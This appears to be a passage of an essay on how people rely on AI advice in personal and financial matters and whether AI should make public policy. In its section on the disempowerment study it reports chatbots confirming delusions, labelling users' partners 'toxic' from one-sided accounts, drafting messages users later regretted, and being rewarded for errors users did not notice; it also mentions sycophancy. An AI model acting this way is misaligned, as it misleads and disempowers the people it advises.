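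Among people who had used AI when choosing a financial product, few reported simply following its suggestion (from 14% for car insurance to 25% for credit cards). Most compared its advice with other sources (62% for credit cards and at least 72% for everything else), and no more than 6% ignored it. Respondents could tick several answers, but someone who checked the advice elsewhere and then took it might have ticked only "compared". The figures for following therefore probably understate how often people ended up with the product the AI had suggested. They are also based on only 630 people divided among several products.

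A second FCA survey, on 24 July 2026, asked 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were thinking of buying some. The results were less reassuring. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*, 56% trusted AI tools for help with investing, and 38% thought it acceptable to invest on the basis of AI output alone. Yet FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* adds that 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Since 38% and 73% add up to more than 100%, at least some respondents must have thought it acceptable to rely on AI output alone while knowing that it can be inaccurate.

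Many of them also misunderstood their legal position. In the July survey, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* explains that general-purpose chatbots fall outside the regulator's remit, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Experience with AI apparently doesn't teach people what protection they have. In the April survey, 41% of those who already used AI for their finances believed they had a formal way to complain if a chatbot's investment advice went wrong, against 21% of all respondents.

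The surveys measured use and trust, not whether the advice was good. Testing that would be fairly easy for some questions and very hard for others, and the schoolteacher's car loan raises both kinds. Suppose she owes £5,000 at 7% interest and has £5,000 in savings earning 4%. Paying off the loan would save her roughly £150 over the next year, less any early repayment charge, and that sum is easy to check. But it would also leave her with no savings if the boiler broke. Whether £150 is worth that worry depends on her, and a chatbot's advice to pay off the loan relies on the assumption that it is, which she may not notice.

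### Measuring the influence of advice

To find out how much advice changes people's minds, psychologists often ask for an estimate, give advice, and then ask again. The weight of advice is the proportion of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the teacher thinks her car would sell for £6,000. A valuation program gives £8,000, and she changes her estimate to £7,000. The weight is (7,000 − 6,000) / (8,000 − 6,000) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the program's figure. When the advice matches her first estimate, the formula would divide by zero, so such cases can't be used to measure the advice's influence.

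Researchers can give two groups the same figure, and tell one that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm. If people move their estimates halfway towards the person's figure but only a third of the way towards the algorithm's, they show algorithm aversion, a term Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015. If they move further towards the algorithm's, they show algorithm appreciation, a term Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore introduced in 2019.

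Both tendencies can be real, because they can arise in different circumstances. One difference is whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. If the program values the teacher's car at £8,000 and it sells for £6,500, she may stop using the program, even if her own guesses are usually less accurate. Someone who has never seen it fail can judge it only by its reputation. People who take advice from chatbots are often in this position, since they rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

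People's willingness to use AI also depends on the task. The FCA's April survey asked respondents whether they would use various possible AI services. If the service only made recommendations, 46% said they would definitely or probably let it review their insurance, but only 24% would let it monitor their bank accounts and suggest what to do. The same person could easily show appreciation of AI advice in one of these tasks and aversion to it in the other.

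People may also accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can correct or overrule it. Across all the services in the survey, 36% would use one that made recommendations, 30% would use one that acted after asking permission each time, and 20% would use one that acted by itself within limits they had set. This pattern is consistent with the idea that control makes people more willing to rely on AI. However, the products were imaginary, and everyone saw the three versions in the same order, which may have made each further step seem more objectionable.

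### Telling good advice from bad

A high weight of advice is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the teacher's estimates of car prices are typically off by £1,000 and the program's by £500, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the combination with the smallest expected error gives the program a weight of

1,000² / (1,000² + 500²) = 0.8.

By that standard, moving halfway is too little. If the typical errors were swapped, the right weight would be 0.2, and moving halfway would be too much. The weight of advice measures only how far she moved, so it can't show whether she moved too little or too much.

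A better test of whether reliance is warranted is whether people follow good advice more often than bad. The test works best when the advice differs from what the person first thought. People who switch to the AI's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong are distinguishing good advice from bad, while people who switch 80% of the time in both cases are not.

Someone can fail this test and still do well. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and the teacher is right 60% of the time. If she always follows it, she will be right 95% of the time, even though she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. But she depends on the assistant staying that accurate, and she wouldn't notice if it got worse, so somebody else would have to check it.

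In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the quality of a chatbot's advice in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult the chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give correct answers to some questions and wrong ones to others.

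People consulted the chatbot on more than half of trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The difference between these two conditions was large by convention (0.81 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions). Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made errors.

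Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one well-defined task but stays in charge of the reasoning. They found that people were more prone to surrender if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

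How well the participants told good advice from bad depends on how many would have been right without help. If half would have been, then in every hundred people the correct chatbot helped 25 of the 50 who would have been wrong (50%), and the faulty one misled 15 of the 50 who would have been right (30%). This assumes that correct answers never mislead anyone and wrong ones never help. On those numbers, people followed good advice more than bad, although they were still misled far too often. If about 58% would have been right unaided, both rates would be 40%, and the participants would have shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. A drop in accuracy when the AI is wrong therefore shows that people relied on it, but does not by itself show that they relied on it blindly.

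The effect was hard to remove. The second experiment put people under time pressure, and the third paid them for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. Payment and feedback weakened the effect somewhat, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. This fits the idea that seeing errors makes people more careful, but suggests that they only partly learn to be careful within a short session.

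The experiments don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life, because the researchers set how often the chatbot would be wrong. They also used short puzzles, which don't represent decisions in general. The accuracy figures don't distinguish participants who checked the chatbot's answer badly from those who didn't check it at all, and only those who didn't check have surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense.

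Some evidence suggests that people are more careful with moral advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalising language models affects people who seek advice from them over time, reports that Landes and colleagues varied how well AI systems justified their moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This is a good sign, but people could still accept bad advice if it came with a fluent argument.

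### Following advice about health, work and relationships

Most questions people ask a chatbot about their own lives have no correct answer to check the advice against. Researchers can still measure whether people follow the advice and whether they are better off for it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured both, carried out for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

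The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, chosen to represent the population. Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In eight of the nine groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the researchers instructed the model to emphasise safety, whether they instructed it to give concrete advice, and whether they gave it personal information about the user. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned to report what they had done and how they felt.

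About 76% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructions about safety or concrete advice made no reliable difference.

People also did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used AI models to rate how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed more than 60% of the advice in the high and very high categories, and the researchers found no clear statistical relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. Among people with very severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, a lower share than for moderate problems.

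This doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless. A person with a serious problem has more reason to act, and advice to see a doctor can be consequential and sensible. The test of warranted reliance would have required giving some people worse advice and seeing whether fewer of them took it. For good ethical reasons, the researchers instead used a filter that checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful. It flagged potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants. The trial therefore shows that people often follow mostly harmless advice, but it doesn't show whether they would follow harmful advice.

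Luettgau and colleagues say they saw no sign of the algorithm aversion found in earlier studies. But every participant talked to an AI, so the trial could not test whether people would have followed a human adviser more. "Following" is also a much looser measure than the weight of advice. It relies on people's own reports, and someone who already meant to take up running may count as having followed advice to exercise. Three in five people in the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which gives some idea of how much this matters.

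Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of change in well-being. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvement than people who hadn't, but this was equally true of hobby advice. Those who followed the advice may simply have been more ready to change something in their lives.

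The study's title says that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a fair summary of a comparison with chatting about hobbies. The trial had no group that went without a conversation, or that talked to a friend or a professional. Two or three weeks is also a short time for a career change to pay off, and such a change may be worth making even if it is unpleasant at first. But the trial does undermine the assumption that people benefit from AI advice if they follow it. Three-quarters of people did what the AI suggested, and on average they were no happier for it than people who had talked about hobbies.

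Other evidence suggests that poor advice does not explain the lack of benefit. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit, an online forum. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall, and higher for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. Popular Reddit replies are a less demanding comparison than advice from a doctor or a careers adviser, though for many people they are a realistic alternative. The rankings also reflect experts' opinions of the advice rather than its results for people who follow it.

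### Handing over moral judgements and decisions

Trials with a single conversation can't show what happens when people use a chatbot repeatedly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI models to classify the conversations so that they could look for patterns without reading people's private messages.

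They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading someone to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't truly their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Deference alone doesn't count, because a patient who follows a doctor's orders may be acting exactly as she would want to. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

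The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In the most severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a delusion, or a user routinely left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. According to Anthropic's own summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type.

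Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. So the risk was greatest where the questions involved values, and the overall rate is low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

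Some users asked the chatbot what to say to a partner, sent the message as written, and came back for the next one. In other conversations, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, although it had only the user's account. Users usually asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them. One group of conversations included about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

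Such clear evidence of harm was rare. Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably lower limits, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The conversations also came from one company's chatbot, whose users may differ from everyone else.

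The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year. They could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

These ratings are another way to test whether people favour good advice over bad. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was well below average when there were signs that people had acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would learn about the mistakes users had noticed,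 but could end up rewarding the chatbot for the ones they hadn't.

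## Are personal choices a fair comparison for public ones?

Written out in full, the argument from personal choice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People rely on AI in personal matters.
2. Their reliance is reasonable, because it serves them by their own standards.
3. Policymaking does not differ from personal choice in any way that matters.
4. So AI should make policy.

People rely on AI, but they usually make the final decision themselves. Most of those who asked it about a financial product, for instance, compared its advice with other sources. If public decisions followed the same pattern, finance ministers would consult AI and then make up their own minds, but the conclusion goes much further than that. The teacher has delegated her pension, which a supporter could cite as a counterexample, but she agreed to the mix of shares and bonds first and can move her money elsewhere.

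Relying on AI serves people by their own standards in some cases but not others. Poorly diversified investors had something to gain from a robo-adviser, while people in the British trial who got a chatbot's advice on personal problems ended up no happier than those who chatted about hobbies. These mixed results don't defeat the argument, which needs only some cases in which reliance is reasonable. But the argument also requires that policymaking be no different from personal choices.

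### From menus to ballots

Schneier's essay on lossy bottlenecks moves from personal choices to politics by comparing ballots to restaurant menus. Most citizens lack the time and knowledge to help write laws, and hundreds of millions of people can't debate at once, so they choose between a few parties. Schneier suggests that AI could keep a much fuller record of what each person wants and use it to design clothes, match people to jobs, or argue for particular policies on a citizen's behalf. He thinks this might also help people whose representatives reflect only the views of the majority that elected them.

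He insists on human deliberation and calls the idea science fiction. He also says that giving an AI such intimate knowledge of its owner raises considerable privacy concerns, and he sees no clear path from today's representative democracies to the system he imagines. He expects these technologies to arrive first in less politically charged fields, such as music recommendation, but he doesn't claim that success with music would justify using them in politics.

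His restaurant also differs from a parliament in that it can cook each diner a different meal. Even a government that knew exactly what each citizen wanted would have to pass one income tax law, and many citizens would dislike it. Ballots do lose information, as Schneier says, but people also use them to settle disagreements about rules that will apply to everyone, and a more detailed record of those disagreements wouldn't settle them.

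### Authority as a service

The best support for treating personal and public choices alike comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which is not about AI. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He answers that authorities are legitimate only if they help people do what those people already have reason to do.

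*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions on authority. The normal justification condition requires that a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority's directives than if she doesn't. The dependence condition requires the authority to base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. The independence condition limits authority to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.

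Suppose the teacher has a duty to pay her fair share towards schools and hospitals. She can't work out the amount alone, and if everyone guessed, the hospitals might run out of money. If the figure parliament sets is closer to her fair share than her own estimate would be, the law gives her a duty to pay it. On Raz's account, this duty is both a reason to pay and a reason not to act on some of her reasons against paying, so she should defer to parliament's figure rather than recalculate whenever she would prefer to spend the money on a holiday. If an AI system weighed the relevant reasons more accurately than parliament does, the same reasoning would seem to favour obeying the system.

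In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz himself compares following an authority to personal choices such as taking advice or using a technical device. In each case a person uses her own judgement in deciding to rely on something else, so she remains ultimately self-reliant. On this view, a driver who obeys a speed limit is doing much the same thing as a driver who follows a satnav.

The dependence condition already excludes some systems. A film service that ranks titles by what will keep people subscribing fails it, because the service isn't designed to weigh the viewer's reasons, even if she happens to enjoy the results. An AI that set taxes to maximise the government's approval ratings would also fail, however accurately it predicted those ratings.

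Taken as a condition about individuals, the independence condition protects private life from AI much better than it protects democracy. Kirby explains that its main purpose is to protect autonomy, meaning that people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they commit to. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives romantic choices as an example of decisions in which using one's own judgement can matter more than getting the answer right. Someone might therefore refuse to let software choose her husband even if she believed that the couples it matched were happier. But no citizen decides the rate of income tax alone. Her vote is one among millions, so losing it would barely reduce her control over her own life.

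A critic who uses Raz's condition against AI policymaking has to extend it from individuals to countries, and argue that a country has reason to make its own laws even if someone else would make better ones. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) defends a similar value, which he calls collective self-determination. Many democrats would accept this value, but it goes beyond what Raz's condition protects.

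### Recognising a better judge

In the 2006 article, Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they can't reliably follow it. Kirby finds this hard to reconcile with Raz's other work on how a government with true beliefs about the good life should treat citizens whose beliefs are false. Kirby argues that Raz can say citizens remain self-reliant when they obey only if legitimacy depends on their reliably believing that the authority meets the conditions. In that case, Raz can't also defend a government that promotes the good life among people who disagree with it.

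The comparison with the satnav holds only if the person believes the system is reliable. The driver follows the device because she thinks it is reliable, so she is still relying on her own judgement. A citizen who obeys a tax system she considers worse than her own judgement may still be acting correctly, but she isn't relying on herself in the same way.

How good would she have to be at recognising a reliable system? Viehoff argues that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliability, so it does them no good if they are just as unreliable at finding the expert. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the teacher is right about 70% of policy questions. One AI system is right about 90% of them and a rival is right about 40%. If *q* is her chance of picking the better system, then by following her pick she will be right

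0.9 × *q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*)

of the time. This is more than 70% only if *q* is above 0.6. If she chose between the systems by tossing a coin, she would be right 65% of the time and would have done better to trust herself. The existence of an excellent system is therefore not enough to make obedience worthwhile, even on a theory as friendly to expertise as Raz's.

### "What makes you boss?"

Critics of Raz object that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create this bond, though Kirby reports that Raz gives consent only a marginal role. The philosopher David Estlund sees a much wider gap between expertise and authority.

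In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. He even grants that voting would be a stupid way to make a life-and-death medical decision. But a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. Estlund calls the direct move from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

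Estlund gave an example in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). If knowing best gave people the right to rule, whether Catholics could impose their laws on everyone else would depend only on whether Catholic doctrine was correct. If the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. Estlund thinks this can't be right, and that the argument is no better if economists take the Catholics' place. Putting an AI system in their place doesn't improve the argument either.

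Caplan had pointed out that a majority also bosses people. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he adds that "because I know best", if accurate, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agrees that majorities boss people and says his question wasn't rhetorical. He thinks some bosses may be legitimate, but not simply because they know best.

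Caplan is right that an argument against rule by experts does not by itself justify rule by voters. Estlund needs a separate defence of democracy, and offers one based on procedures that all reasonable citizens could accept. But Caplan's answer depends on the words "if accurate", and in politics people disagree about what is accurate. Even if one of them is right, the others still want to know why they should have to live by that person's opinion.

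Personal advice rarely raises the question of whether the adviser has a right to be obeyed. The teacher can ignore a chatbot that tells her to pay off her car loan, but if she ignores an income tax set by an AI system, the tax office will fine her. An adviser's good record may be reason enough to take its advice, but on Estlund's view, a good record can't by itself give anyone the right to make law.

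### Five differences and five cases

Films and income tax differ in so many ways that it is hard to see which differences matter. Cases that fall between them help. A default pension fund invests employees' contributions unless they choose another fund. A music service picks a playlist for a shared house. Adaptive traffic lights adjust their timing to the traffic that sensors detect. An independent central bank sets interest rates to control inflation.

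| | Can people opt out? | Who bears a mistake? | How soon do results show? | Do people agree on the goal? | Does the state enforce the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default pension fund | Yes | Mainly the saver | After decades | Mostly | No |
| Playlist for a shared house | Yes, by leaving the room | Everyone in the house | Immediately | Often not | No |
| Adaptive traffic lights | Hardly | Everyone on the road | Within days | Mostly | Yes |
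| Independent central bank | Hardly | Everyone, unequally | After a year or more | Mostly on the target | Not directly |
| Income tax | Hardly | Everyone, unequally | After years | No | Yes |

**Consent and exit.** The teacher can cancel her film subscription tonight, but she can avoid income tax only by earning less or moving abroad. Her freedom to cancel protects her from a bad service and gives the company a reason to improve. Savers can also leave the default pension fund, but if most never look at it, staying is poor evidence that they approve of it, and their freedom to leave does little to justify what the fund's managers do with their money.

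If the teacher follows a bad film recommendation, she wastes her own evening, but if a tax system rests on a bad forecast, other people lose services or jobs. She can take risks with her own savings that she has no right to take with her neighbour's, so even if it is reasonable for her to rely on AI herself, that doesn't show it would be reasonable to impose it on him. Human politicians' mistakes also harm other people, so this difference is a reason to demand better evidence before anyone makes policy. It would also count in favour of an AI that really did make fewer mistakes.

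**Feedback.** As Viehoff points out, people who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and people who know little about medicine can compare doctors' success rates. Engineers can likewise judge traffic lights by changing the software at some junctions and comparing the queues. A government that raises income tax may have to wait years for the full effects, and by then a recession or a change in world trade may have affected the same figures. It also can't rerun those years with the old tax. Central banks face long delays too, but they can compare published inflation with a numerical target. The pension fund has some of the slowest feedback in the table, and people accept the fund partly because savers who distrust it can leave.

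More data could eventually help with slow feedback, but not with disagreement about what a policy is for. Viehoff argues that a person can check someone else's moral judgements only against her own considered view. If the teacher cares more about equality than her neighbour does, they will judge different AI systems to be reliable on taxes, even if both are careful. The same tax law still has to apply to both. Viehoff concludes that in a society with diverse moral views, moral expertise is unlikely to give any expert authority over most citizens.

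The shared playlist shows that this problem exists outside politics. Suppose two housemates would rate an evening of pop at 9 out of 10 and the third at 1, while all three would rate jazz at 6. Pop has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but only because averaging lets two people's enjoyment offset the third's displeasure. Even if the software predicted every rating perfectly, the housemates would still have to decide whether to accept that trade-off, and they may prefer to take turns.

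Expertise matters much more when people have already settled the goal. Viehoff imagines a passenger having a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger what to do, and she should follow his orders because she already has a duty to help. He doesn't need to know more than she does about whether that duty exists. Similarly, Viehoff suggests that a government's chief scientist may have authority over how people avoid spreading a disease if a democratic decision has already given them a duty to avoid spreading it.

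An independent central bank is in roughly this position if elected politicians set its inflation target. An AI could be given the same job, and if it met the target more reliably than a committee of economists, that would be a serious argument for using it. But the target leaves open how fast to bring inflation down. Higher interest rates hurt people with mortgages and help people with savings, and lowering inflation faster may put more people out of work, so whoever chooses the speed is choosing among these groups. Traffic lights raise the same problem on a small scale, since a setting that reduces the average delay for cars may make pedestrians wait longer.

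Viehoff also separates two reasons for obeying an expert. People might owe her obedience because of her expertise, or they might owe it to whoever holds a certain office, and want an expert to hold it. A central bank governor is an example of the second. If the government appointed the second-best candidate, her decisions would still stand, and the best candidate could not overrule her, even if he were right. Similarly, an AI's accuracy could give parliament a reason to put it in charge of interest rates, but its authority would come from parliament's decision.

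**Coercion.** Coercion matters mainly because it takes away the option of ignoring a bad decision, so the other safeguards have to be stronger. It doesn't always rule out letting AI decide. The state fines drivers who ignore traffic lights, yet few people would object to software choosing how long each light stays red. Drivers mostly want the same thing from the lights, engineers can quickly find and correct a bad setting, and elected authorities can replace the system. Decisions can also do harm without coercion, as the central bank gives ordinary citizens no orders but can hurt them far more than a badly timed traffic light.

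None of the five differences rules out AI decisions by itself, but all five apply to income tax. Disagreement about the goal weakens the argument from personal choice the most. The teacher's reliance on AI is reasonable because it serves her by her own standards, but citizens who disagree about fair taxation have no shared standard by which a tax system could serve them all. The comparison works much better for narrow tasks, where people already agree on what they want and can see fairly soon whether they are getting it.

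### When private recommendations add up

So far the comparison has treated a film recommendation as a private matter between a service and a viewer. Lazar's account of algorithmic intermediaries challenges this. He uses this term for the systems through which people now communicate and deal with each other, including social networks, search engines, online marketplaces, music services and chatbots.

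Lazar identifies three ways in which these systems affect power. The companies behind them can promote, demote or ban users. The systems also change what users can do to one another, for instance by making harassment easier. And over time, by changing millions of relationships, they change culture, politics and markets. A musician who wants a large audience may have to accept whatever terms the dominant services offer. If a search engine changes its ranking, some businesses gain customers and others lose them, including businesses whose owners never agreed to anything. The teacher can cancel her music subscription, but the people around her will still listen to what the services recommend, and she will still hear songs that musicians write to suit those services.

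Lazar's example from finance is Aladdin, a platform for analysing risk and trading from the investment company BlackRock. He says it manages $22 trillion of assets, though that figure doesn't show how much the software decides and how much fund managers decide. Even so, if many managers rely on the same estimate of risk, an error in it could lead them all to sell at once, which could cause a crash even if each manager had good reason to trust the estimate.

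Lazar argues that systems like these already govern, meaning that they settle, put into practice and enforce a community's norms, often without giving orders. In Meta's virtual world, for example, the software keeps a boundary around each user's avatar so that other users can't grope it. Lazar extends this into a thought experiment called Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where people spend most of their time and never have to obey a law, because the software makes every forbidden act impossible. The designers would still have enormous power over everyone else, and Lazar thinks they would need a right to that power.

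This complicates the contrast between advice people can ignore and laws they can't, because someone who controls which options exist can influence what people choose without advising or commanding them.

People's acceptance of AI's power over culture and markets doesn't show that this power is justified, especially when they accepted it through small choices such as playing a playlist. Supporters of the argument from personal choice therefore can't rely on that acceptance to defend letting AI govern taxation, even if it looks like a smaller step now. Lazar argues that authority over algorithmic intermediaries must come from the community subject to them. He would keep the intermediaries, because people gain too much from them to abolish them and good design could make people's relationships freer and more equal.

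His argument weakens the claim that private reliance is reasonable more than it weakens the distinction between private and public choices. A listener can be right to follow a playlist for her own purposes, while millions of people doing the same give a company power that none of them meant to give it. Her good reasons for listening are little evidence that the company should have that power. So we have to ask who may set the rules for a music service as well as for a tax, though the question may be easier to answer for the service, since listeners can still leave and the company can't fine them for doing so.

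## Would AI make better policy?

If AI made better policy than people do, there would be a case for letting it do so, whether or not people already let software make personal choices such as picking a playlist or a pension. This argument needs evidence that AI is good at policymaking.

### The shallow defence

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds the argument from three premises:

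1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. The society should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

He tentatively concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policies. People would still choose the goals, so this would be a technocracy with AI in place of the experts.

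To test the argument, Sætra imagines that a society discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals, constraints and information, and it gives them decisions. In rigorous tests, it does significantly better than human experts at achieving those goals, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra says the society should use the box if God made it.

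The thought experiment sets aside whether AI can really do this and who made the box. Sætra says his paper is "null and void" unless AI becomes capable enough. He accepts that giving AI power also, in a sense, gives power to its makers, most of whom want to make a profit.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion goes too far. The third premise covers only certain areas, so it can't justify giving AI power over the rest. If AI finds the best policy, parliament could pass it into law, which would satisfy the second premise just as well. Sætra acknowledges that rule by AI is only one of several possible conclusions. To rule out the alternatives, he would have to show that people would do worse if they took the AI's advice but kept the final decision.

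### A duty to consult

A more modest argument is that governments would have a duty to consult an AI system that was ethically sound and provably better at judging policies, unless they had an overriding reason not to. It rests on the philosopher Jason Brennan's competence principle, under which it is presumed unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent decisions. If officials owe the public competent decisions, they must use good methods as well as make an effort. A finance minister who ignored a provably better way of judging a tax because she preferred her own instincts would be failing the people who pay it.

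A duty to consult is much weaker than a duty to obey, but arithmetic shows why one might seem to lead to the other. Suppose a government faces 100 yes-or-no decisions and the system is right about 80 of them. If ministers always follow it, they get 80 right. If they overrule it ten times at random, on average they correct two mistakes and spoil eight good answers, which leaves 74 right. Overruling the system helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they pick. Ministers might not be able to pick such cases, since Shaw and Nave's participants often failed to catch a chatbot's errors even in short puzzles.

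The example, however, assumes that every decision has a right answer. A minister who rejects the system's advice may accept all its predictions but disagree about what the country's goals should be. Ministers could still act on that disagreement if they were required to consult the system but not to obey it.

### Policies designed for simulations and games

Researchers have tried letting AI design policies on a small scale. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. In their simulated economy, AI agents acting as citizens learned to respond to taxes, while another AI learned to set them. The researchers compared its taxes with a free market with no taxes, a version of the US federal tax schedule, and a schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work on optimal taxation.

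Compared with the free market, the AI's taxes raised equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%. The researchers scored the balance between the two by multiplying equality by productivity, which gave the AI about 1.31 times the free market's score (1.47 × 0.89). All the tax systems reduced productivity, but the AI's reduced it least. According to Sætra, the simulated citizens could also game the tax system, and the AI coped with this.

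The experiment showed that the method can work, but its citizens were programs, and real people might respond differently to the same taxes. The AI's success also depended on the score the researchers chose. Given the same results, a government that cared only about productivity would choose the free market.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used real people instead. Players in an online investment game each received money and decided how much to keep and how much to share for everyone's benefit. The game then returned the shared revenue under either a rule designed by people or one designed by an AI. The researchers trained the AI to find a rule that a majority of players would prefer.

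To see why this is difficult, suppose one player has 10 coins, three others have 2 each, and the organisers double whatever the players put into a shared fund.

| How the fund is paid out | What self-interested players do | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contributions | Put in everything | 20, 4, 4, 4 |
| Equally | Put in nothing, because each coin returns only half a coin to its owner | 10, 2, 2, 2 |
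| Half in proportion to contributions, half in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players put in | Put in everything | 14, 6, 6, 6 |

The equal split leaves the poorer players worst off, although it sounds kindest to them. The mixed rule gives them the most while still making it worthwhile for the rich player to contribute. The AI's rule in the experiment likewise made up for some of the inequality that players started with, and it penalised those who kept their own money while benefiting from everyone else's. *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of this work, adds that when all players started with the same amount, the AI rewarded contributions more than proportionally. Its rule won more votes than a strictly proportional one.

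This is better evidence than a simulation because real people responded to the rules and voted on them. But the game had two advantages that most governments lack. Success was defined by the vote, and players could see a rule's results within a single game.

### How well AI predicts events

More recent evidence comes mainly from forecasting, which is a large part of finding good policies. The human standard is not especially high. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and checking which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a select group who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

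AI has quickly caught up with skilled human forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

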